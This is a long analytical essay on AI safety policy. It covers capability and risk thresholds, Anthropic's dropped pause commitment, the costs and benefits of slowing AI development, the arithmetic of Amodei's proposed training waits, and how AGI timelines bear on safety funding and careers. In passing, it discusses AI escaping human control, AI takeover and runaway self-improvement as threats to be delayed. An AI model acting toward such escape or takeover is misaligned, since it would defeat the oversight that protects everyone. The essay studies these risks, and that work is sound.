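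Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The public could accept the conclusion without seeing the details when the margin was wide, but now that it is narrow, the conclusion depends on the details the company most wants to keep secret.

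### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company could instead set a limit on harm, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a risk threshold in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The three researchers consider this more principled than a capability threshold because harm is what people care about. They also consider it much harder to apply, because the company has to estimate a probability.

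If N groups a year attempt an attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success by s, the model adds about N × s successful attacks a year. Suppose experts think that N is between 1 and 100, and that s is between 0.01 and 1 percentage points. The model could therefore add anywhere from one successful attack in 10,000 years to one every year. A risk threshold of one attack in a century falls within that range, so the estimate can't show whether the model is above or below it. Raman and colleagues make the same point about rare or novel catastrophes, for which estimates may span "a very broad plausible range".

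A capability threshold avoids N, but it leaves out safeguards that make the same ability less dangerous, such as customer checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA or effective filters on the model itself. A company that looks only at ability can't tell when society's defences have improved enough for it to relax.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose a capability threshold, and then base its day-to-day decisions on that threshold. The company would use the imprecise risk estimate once, with a margin of safety, to set the threshold, rather than at every release. The three authors would give risk estimates a more direct role as the estimates improve.

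*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by a team from the non-profit SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks. The team divided each attack into steps, asked experts how a given test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage, and combined the answers by simulation. The results show which step contributes most to the danger, and therefore where a safeguard would do the most good. But the numbers come largely from expert judgement, so they are better for comparing risks than for deciding whether an AI model is slightly over a capability threshold.

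Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the first of its regular Risk Reports the same month, arguing that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. In May METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A claim that risk is "very low" is about probability and needs a fuller argument than a finding that a model is far below a threshold.

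### Automatic responses and planned reviews

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating thresholds as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a threshold means when a model reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

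Yet their study also recommends explicit triggers for reassessment. One is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and another is the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would prompt a review of existing plans rather than a particular response.

Leaving everything to a review is risky because the reviewers may have reasons to find that nothing needs to change. A company that has spent heavily on a model, and whose rivals are about to release theirs, will be tempted to interpret a doubtful test in its own favour. If it commits to safeguards beforehand, outsiders can hold it to the commitment and its staff can build the safeguards in time. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had made the right decision about that model in February 2026, but that its process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer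 for later models.

As with compute thresholds, how automatic a safeguard is should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. A company can safely promise to switch on filters whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability, but a trigger for halting development can reasonably start an urgent review instead. A useful compromise is to make the safeguard the default and require the company to publish its reasons if it doesn't apply it.

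### The dropped promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop. Version 3 of the policy removed this unilateral commitment. *Time* reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

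Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability levels had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, and tests could not show whether a model was dangerous. Governments had been slow to regulate, and no company could meet the most demanding security requirements alone. Its main reason was that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone.

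Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that abandoning yes-or-no thresholds could allow danger to grow gradually, without any one moment setting off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement, signed by more than 1,000 people, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitment among their reasons.

The ambiguity of the tests is a weak argument for the change by itself. The tests were also ambiguous in May 2025, and Anthropic responded by assuming the worst and adding safeguards, which was practical because they imposed little burden. A pause would make the company lose its competitive position, so justifying one would require much better evidence of danger, which the tests can't provide. The argument about competitors is stronger, but it applied just as well when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise to stop is tested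 only when stopping is hard. Late in 2026 the company delayed training its next model by several weeks, but it did so voluntarily, not because a model had reached a threshold.

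## Whether to slow AI development, and by how much

Supporters and opponents of slowing AI development can agree on the direction of every effect of a slowdown and still disagree about whether to slow down. Some of the effects are good and some are bad, so the answer depends on their size.

A slowdown would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI systems before those systems become dangerous, and give legislatures and regulators more time to prepare. But it would also let rivals catch up, which is bad if they are less careful, and it would delay the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

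A slowdown could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. If companies stop training new models but keep buying chips and improving their methods, the next model they train will be a bigger advance than usual, and testers will have less chance to notice a new danger while it is still small. The training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so a one-year halt to training could end with a fivefold increase all at once. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives this "algorithmic overhang" as a reason to restrict how companies use new models instead of halting training.

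Extra time for safety research is valuable only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own. He thinks studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, and that researchers can learn much more from today's models.

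A forecast that AI is coming sooner is not enough to decide whether to slow development, because slowing down has both good and bad effects. A shorter timeline makes each month of safety research more valuable, but the bad effects of slowing down remain, and one of them may get worse. If research speeds up everywhere, a rival that is a given distance behind needs less time to catch up.

### The amounts that matter

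The delay from a slowdown depends on who takes part. Suppose the leading company stops for D months while its nearest rival, G months behind, continues at the same pace. Dangerous AI is then delayed by D or G months, whichever is smaller. If the lead is three months, even a ten-year stop delays dangerous AI by only three months.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These are rough upper bounds, but anyone who thinks safety research needs five more years can still conclude that American companies won't gain that much time by stopping on their own. The lead over Chinese models could grow, however, if the United States tightened chip export controls, or if Chinese developers had been relying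 on American models to improve their own.

The result also depends on how people use the time. A company that devotes a tenth of its research to safety for a year does less safety work than if it devoted half for four months.

Slowing AI development postpones its benefits, so a delay has to reduce risk enough to make up for that loss. Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe would be as bad as going without AI's benefits for Y years. Leaving aside rivals and later jumps in AI progress, a delay of d years is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than d / Y.

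| Delay | Cut in risk needed if Y is 50 | Cut in risk needed if Y is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.08 percentage points | 0.008 points |
| 4 months | 0.7 points | 0.07 points |
| 1 year | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 12 years | 24 points | 2.4 points |

The last row roughly matches a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group has proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, which would be a 12-year delay if it would otherwise arrive in 2028. With Y at 50, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent should reject such a delay even if it removed all the risk. With Y at 500, the same person should accept it if it removed a sixth of the risk. For a 14-day delay, the required cut in risk is tiny in both columns, so believing that the delay would help at all is nearly enough to justify it.

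Each extra year of delay, like each part of any package, should do more good than harm on its own. If Y is 50, a second year that cuts the risk by only one percentage point doesn't meet that standard, even if the first year cut it by five.

### Elmore's case for a pause on any timeline

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore argues that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close. Elmore thinks a pause would be right even if AI turned out to be moving faster than expected, because a pause does not depend on exactly how advanced AI is. Elmore also thinks a plan that has to change with each new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

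Elmore has also seen forecasts lead some people to abandon projects that would have their greatest effect in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat the median date as a deadline, although a project can do good before its effect peaks, and AI may arrive later than the median. Michael Dickens, replying to the post, adds that no amount of forecasting will produce much confidence, so people need a plan that works when the forecast is wrong. Dickens thinks a slowdown works in more possible futures than any other plan, particularly if a treaty applies it to every developer at once.

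Trevor Levin replied with five questions that a narrower forecast would help to answer:

- Will the current American administration, or people it governs, make the most important decisions about AI? The answer affects everyone's political strategy, including PauseAI's.
- Will the people making those decisions remember what others said in 2025? If so, public communication is worth more compared with research.
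- Will the decisions come so soon that someone who goes to graduate school now will miss them?
- Should philanthropists spend their money now or save it?
- Will the most transformative models resemble today's? Technical safety research on current models is worth more if they will.

Levin's list shows that a campaign for a pause needs dates, but not that the pause itself does. Caleb P, another reader, makes a similar point about campaigners, who have to decide how quickly to use their money and people, and whether to expect alarming incidents before society loses control.

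David Kristoffersson cites Carl Shulman's argument that pausing too early might spoil the chance of agreeing to a pause later, when AI is improving fastest and a pause would do the most good. Elmore thinks trying to time a pause is too clever, and that people need years to get used to the idea. A disaster caused by an AI system will strengthen the case for a pause mainly among people who already believe a pause could prevent such disasters. Will Aldred adds that political influence tends to grow when people use it successfully, citing research on American presidents and Congress. That may not apply to a pause that passes without visible benefit and leaves voters feeling misled.

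Elmore's argument is stronger for campaigning than for pausing. A campaign takes years to build and its organisers can stop it at any time, so starting one makes sense under a wide range of AI timelines. A pause is harder to justify if dangerous AI is decades away, because society would lose years of benefits while researchers studied models that might have little in common with the dangerous ones. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be hundreds of times worse than a year's delay could still support a pause then, but that conclusion depends on the size of the loss as well as the direction of the risk.

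### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law to control the speed of AI development and announced that Anthropic had taken some first steps on its own. Three of the measures have a definite length:

- Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.
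- As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.
- The law would impose a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on all companies, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

The waits are meant to prevent a runaway process in which each AI model builds a better successor without human involvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted the six-week delay for a different purpose, to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

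Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. But in September he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

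*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's response. The group agrees with Amodei that AI development should slow, but wants a much larger slowdown. It thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. It favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate that agreement. If China seemed determined to race ahead regardless, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without the US losing its lead.

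Amodei and the AI Futures Project could agree on when superintelligence will arrive and still disagree about whether and how much to slow AI development, because their dispute is mostly about how long safety research will take. If the research needs one more year, a slowdown among American companies might provide most of that time. If it needs ten, only an agreement that includes China could. Forecasters have put far more effort into predicting AI's capabilities than into predicting how long it will take to make AI safe.

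### How a six-week delay becomes two or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, that delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. As Lifland and colleagues explained in August, the model estimates how much effective compute is needed to automate coding, using evidence such as how much AI already speeds up programmers' work. More capable AI speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster. Delaying one training run barely slows this process, because Anthropic's researchers keep working with help from their existing models.

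A much simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose research runs at speed v₁ with the existing model and would run at speed v₂ with the new one. A delay of D days then costs

D × (1 − v₁ / v₂)

days of progress. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster, a 42-day delay costs 2.4 days. If it would double the speed, the same delay costs 21 days. The calculation assumes that the company carries on with all its other research, and that the delayed model catches up once training starts because it benefits from any methods discovered in the meantime. If the company stopped all its research for six weeks, it would lose the full 42 days.

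Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects the model overestimates it, because Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay hardly set the company back.

The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. It doesn't include the benefits of better security and alignment, which were the main reasons for the delay. If the six weeks prevent a theft of the weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if research didn't slow down at all.

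### Why repeated waits cost more

A 14-day wait after every new model has a larger effect than a single six-week delay, because it delays each model and also slows the research that produces the next one. The table shows the estimated delay to three milestones. The first two columns come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model.

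| Wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | no estimate |

Lifland gives single ranges for a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the division between the last two rows is approximate.

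The total delay depends on how much AI speeds up research. If researchers always use models that are w days old, research is slower at each moment by roughly w times the rate at which it is accelerating. Adding up those losses gives a total delay of about

w × ln(final research speed / initial research speed),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If AI makes research seven times as fast by the end, a 14-day wait costs about 27 days, but if it only doubles the speed, the wait costs about ten. The formula is less accurate for longer waits, which gain less than it predicts. In Gould and Bostock's results, the total delay is 2.6 times the length of the wait when the wait is 14 days, and 2.1 times when it is 60.

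These estimates also assume that nobody evades the rule. Lifland calls it "generous" to assume that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of small improvements and claim that none qualified. annawang's version would prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait.

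In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) uses simpler arithmetic and calculates a longer delay. He supposes that AI is six generations from escaping human control and that no progress happens during the waits, so six 14-day waits delay it by 84 days. He considers these assumptions favourable to Amodei, and still finds the offer hopelessly inadequate.

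Estimates of the time gained from a 14-day wait therefore range from about two to 12 weeks, partly because they concern different milestones. All of them fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei described in September, so the difference doesn't matter to anyone who wants that much time. Even a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain less than half a year. But a legislature that had already decided to gain, say, four months would need a more precise estimate to choose the length of the wait.

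METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. At that rate, even if the company did nothing for six weeks, it would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

### Whether one company should stop alone

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Amodei's position makes more sense if Anthropic is safer than its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives illustrative figures of an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI and 60 percent if a competitor does. On those figures, if Anthropic stopped and nobody followed, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points.

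If Anthropic stopped, it might persuade others to stop too. Suppose a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 percent. Stopping alone would then be the better choice if it had more than a two in three chance of persuading the others. That is a lot to expect, but the required chance is lower if Anthropic is not much safer than its competitors. If things would almost certainly go badly whichever developer came first, as Häggström fears, any delay would help.

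A partial slowdown is easier to justify. Suppose Anthropic is sure to come first at its present speed, and that going slower would raise its own chance of a good outcome from 80 to 88 percent. Slowing down is then worthwhile unless it gives a competitor more than a 29 percent chance of coming first. To use this rule, Anthropic would need a rough estimate of its lead, but not a date for superintelligence.

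### Sacks's objections

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to go ahead and slow down, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He objected mainly to what the companies wanted from the government, and rejected any exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and any government approval process that would replace product liability.

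This leaves the companies with the problem of trusting one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. If each would slow down only when the others did, they need an agreement, and antitrust law is meant to prevent agreements between competitors to hold back a product. Amodei also thinks some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

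Liability may not be enough either, because it punishes a company after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that regulation should supplement liability, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued.

In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use the law to protect large companies from competition. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small, custom models can't. This is a good reason to limit mandatory audits to the most capable models. It is a weaker argument against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models and would burden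 the leading companies most. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify. If the rules were expanded to cover small models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

### Building the ability to slow down

A government can prepare to slow AI development without deciding to do it. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures that day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories want the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to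 pace automated research*.

Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. This wording probably helped the organisers, since people can want the option of a slowdown whether they expect to need it next year or doubt they ever will. OpenAI supported the letter on the grounds that the world may need to slow AI development "at some point in the future". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the request, argues that without groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

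The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already make companies slow down with little setup time. Recent events give this some support. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. But outsiders can more easily see whether a company has released a model than whether its researchers are using one internally. Checking what is happening inside a Chinese company is harder still, so an international slowdown needs much more preparation than a domestic one.

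annawang's proposal shows what some of that preparation would involve. A developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights, then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at ten days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use a model early, for example to counter another model that was already causing harm. A government could train auditors, define which models the rule covers and set penalties before anyone agreed on how long the wait should be.

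A directional forecast is enough to justify most of the work on tools for slowing AI development. If there is a reasonable chance that governments will need these tools, and they take years to build, it makes sense to start early, and little is lost if nobody ever uses them. The main danger is that a government could misuse the power to stop a company's research, for instance to favour a competitor. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

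Longer slowdowns require more precise forecasts. A 14-day wait has little downside, and a company can drop it if it doesn't work. Lifland also values it as practice. A wait of 60 to 90 days requires a rough estimate of its benefits, but an agency could adjust the length as evidence came in. Before stopping development for several years, a government would need to know how far behind its rivals are, how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and what harm the delay would do. If those estimates were wrong, the slowdown could do more harm than good.

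Elmore's version of a pause would last until it is safe to continue, so nobody would have to choose its length in advance. Someone would still have to judge when AI had become safe enough, and Lifland warns that such judgements are bound to be disputed given the present state of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Regulators could enforce that limit without first agreeing on how dangerous each model is, but they would still have to decide how high to set it.

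## Dividing research money and careers across timelines

How people working on AI safety should use their time and money depends partly on how soon they expect AGI. A funder can spend money on safety now or invest it and have more to spend later, and a student can start work now or train first. A forecast that AGI will arrive sooner than previously expected is a reason to act earlier, but waiting also has benefits, so the direction of the forecast may not be enough to decide.

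### A model of when to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats all donors who care about AI risk as one funder. Each year the funder buys "research", which includes technical knowledge and trained people, and "influence" over how others develop AGI. Unspent money earns a return.

The model's user supplies about 40 inputs, including a timeline, a starting sum, and an estimate of how hard it is to make AGI safe. Cook guesses that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, which is a reason to spread spending over time. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, so there is reason not to buy it too early.

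The best schedule is the one that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt.

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the probability that it goes well if it arrives then. The last factor discounts the future by 2 percent a year, because some other disaster might make the work useless. As the funder accumulates research and influence, Q rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

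The table gives the approximate best spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital per year.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 2040 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| 2050 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The best spending rate is higher for earlier dates in every column. But learning that safety is harder than expected raises the best rate if the median date is 2030 and lowers it if the median is 2040 or 2050. One likely reason is that a funder with decades to go can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. So a funder who learns that the problem is harder needs some idea of the date to know whether to spend faster or slower.

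Following the best schedule usually raises the chance of success by only 5 to 15 percent compared with spending each year's investment returns and leaving the capital alone.

### What a better timeline is worth to the funder

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to compare two timelines. The short one has a median of 2027, with a 50 percent chance of AGI between 2025 and 2030. The medium one has a median of 2039, with a 50 percent chance between 2030 and 2060. The table gives the discounted probability that AGI goes well.

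| | Short timeline is right | Medium timeline is right |
|---|---|---|
| Funder follows the best plan for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Funder follows the best plan for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who moves from near-certainty in the medium timeline to near-certainty in the short one, and changes plans, gains 20 percent (from 0.178 to 0.213). The opposite move gains 35 percent (from 0.127 to 0.172). Cook's summary gives 40 percent for the first move and 20 percent for the second, but seems to have them reversed. The detailed results and Cook's discussion of them show the largest gains for people who were wrongly confident in short timelines, because money they spend early can no longer grow. In a second version of the model, where the resource is the community's capacity to do useful work, the gains are 18 percent for the first move and about 45 percent for the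 second.

These figures imply a break-even probability. If the funder has to choose one of the two plans, the plan for the short timeline is better only when the probability of that timeline is above

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.035) = 56 percent,

where 0.045 is the loss from wrongly planning for the short timeline and 0.035 is the loss from wrongly planning for the medium one. At even odds, the plan for the medium timeline has an expected value of 0.175. Knowing which timeline was right would raise that to about 0.193, so even perfect information is worth at most 10 percent to an undecided funder.

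Ordinary updates are much less valuable. Cook found little or no gain when the probability of the short timeline changed by less than ten percentage points, and very little when it moved between 40 and 60 percent. This is expected near a flat optimum, where small errors do little harm. The exceptions are parts of the model where a small shift toward the short timeline moves a lot of spending forward.

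In 2022 the funder also didn't need to know the date, because the advice was to spend more whichever timeline was right. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3 percent of its capital a year, less than the best rate in every cell of the first table.

### A model with a much lower rate

Michael Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes a simpler model. Once a decade, a funder decides how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is needed or when AGI will arrive. If too little research has been done when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things.

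If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, the funder's best spending rate peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent if AGI hasn't appeared. If the median is 100 years away, the best rate is zero for 50 years and about 1 percent a year after that.

Dickens agrees with Cook and Corlouer that shorter timelines call for faster spending. But Dickens's highest spending rate is 5 percent, while Cook and Corlouer's rates for a median of 2030, eight years away when they wrote, are five to seven times as high. Much of the gap probably arises because Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making AGI go well and has no use for money left over. When Dickens tried that assumption in an earlier draft, shorter timelines still called for faster spending, but the funder spent a much larger share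 of its money each decade and, under some conditions, spent everything at once.

### Which results have survived

The timelines in both models are out of date. Dickens took the 2050 median from old surveys. Cook and Corlouer cited a Metaculus median of 2040, which had moved to about 2033 by early 2026. Cook's short timeline gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2025, but by most definitions AGI didn't arrive by then. The short timeline's median of 2027 is still close to some serious forecasts. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI supports the medium timeline. The disagreement Cook modelled therefore remains, but a funder now has four fewer years to invest.

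The available funding has also changed. Cook and Corlouer based their model's starting sum partly on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, then about $17 billion, and his company FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. In their model, halving the starting sum lowers the chance of success from 32 to 22 percent, a larger proportional loss than planning for the wrong timeline causes.

The specific spending rates are therefore no longer a good guide. Neither is the conclusion that funders spend too little, because it depends on what they spend now. Two results are more durable: the best spending rate rises as AGI gets closer, and small changes in a timeline hardly matter.

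Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly, which is least realistic when little time is left. Forethought thinks that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, funders will struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before then. A funder who accepted that date should want to spend quickly but might not be able to.

### Levin's master's degree

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (June 2026) applies AI timelines to one person's choice between taking a policy job in January 2027 and first spending two years on a master's degree. Levin assumes that the degree makes each later year of work 40 percent more effective until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that.

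Suppose the median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033. Without the degree, the person has seven years of work before then. With it, the person has five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without the degree, so the two options tie at seven.

When Levin uses a full distribution instead of the median, the degree comes out only slightly ahead. The degree adds the equivalent of 1.2 years of work if AI arrives at the end of 2036 or later, but loses two years and gains nothing if AI arrives at the end of 2028. Because the gains and losses have different limits, the result depends on how likely very early and very late arrivals are, which a median doesn't show.

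Levin then turns to the post's proposed target, the time when people make the most important decisions about AI, and asks how much of those decisions' importance falls in each period. The first column of the table shows estimates Levin borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The second column also accounts for leverage, meaning how much a given effort changes the outcome if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Levin assumes that work has three times as much leverage before 2029 as in 2029 to 2036, and a third as much after 2036.

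| | Importance of decisions | Importance adjusted for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 percent | 44 percent |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25 percent | 24 percent |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20 percent | 19 percent |
| After 2036 | 40 percent | 13 percent |
| Score up to 2036 without the degree | 60 | 87 |
| Score up to 2036 with the degree | 63 | 60 |

The scores in the last two rows are calculated from Levin's weights. Without the degree, the person works in all three periods up to 2036, and the score is the sum of the three weights. With the degree, the person misses the first period, and the score is the sum of the other two weights multiplied by 1.4. Levin says the degree wins "more decisively" when the weights reflect importance, but in this calculation it scores only 5 percent higher. When the weights also include leverage, getting the degree scores much lower than skipping it.

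More generally, let w be the share of importance that falls during the course, out of everything up to 2036, and let b be the boost from the degree. The degree is worth taking when

b(1 − w) > 1.

With a boost of 1.4, w has to be below 29 percent. It is 25 percent in the first column and about 50 percent in the second. A forecast that AI is coming sooner raises w, but the student needs to know whether it raises w past 29 percent.

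The leverage multiplier doesn't need to be precise, however. Levin warns that the figures may be "totally wrong", since they come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. But the degree is the worse choice whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. If the student knows that the multiplier is at least 1.5, for example, they can decide without knowing whether it is two or four.

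A project that is far better than the alternatives can remain the best choice despite much more uncertainty about dates. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80 percent of its value. If it would otherwise be twice as good as the next best project, it is still clearly the better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

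### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

Levin's conclusion depends on leverage being higher when timelines are short, and there are good arguments that it is. Levin summarizes two of Greenblatt's. If AI arrives soon, few other people will have worked on the problem, so each person's effort counts for more. It is also easier to know what to do, because we can probably name the companies, techniques and political leaders that will matter. Others add that an AI takeover is more likely on short timelines, so there is more risk to reduce.

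Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published in January 2026, argues that this is only part of the calculation. The benefit of preventing a takeover is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

The second factor also changes with the date. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, AI will probably improve more slowly afterwards, and institutions will have more time to prevent a small group from seizing power. But China is more likely to be ahead by then, which Forethought considers a large drawback because it thinks power would be more concentrated if China led.

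Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, estimated this second factor separately. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, Mia put it at 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while Will put it at 0.044 and 0.068. Mia's estimates are four to five times Will's, but both rank 2035 above 2027 and 2045. Comparing 2027 with 2035 requires only the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, which is 1.3 for Mia and 1.5 for Will. On those figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 scenario would have more leverage in a 2027 scenario only if they could cut it there by more than 1.3 points, using Mia's estimates, or 1.5 points, using Will's.

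This agreement is less secure than it looks. Mia and Will write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

Forethought concludes that different people have the most leverage on different timelines. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage on short timelines. Funders probably have more if AI research is automated around 2035, because their money can grow and they will have time to build organisations that can use it. The effective altruism community's resources have grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, they would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035, though other donors and governments would also be spending more by then. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups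 that use AI, may have the most leverage on even longer timelines, since their work is wasted if AI takes over first.

None of this directly contradicts Levin, but Forethought's argument for focusing on short timelines applies less strongly to a student choosing a first job than to an experienced researcher or policymaker. If two years of entry-level work before 2029 would have little influence, the right multiplier could be below 1.2, which would make the degree the better choice.

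### Splitting a budget

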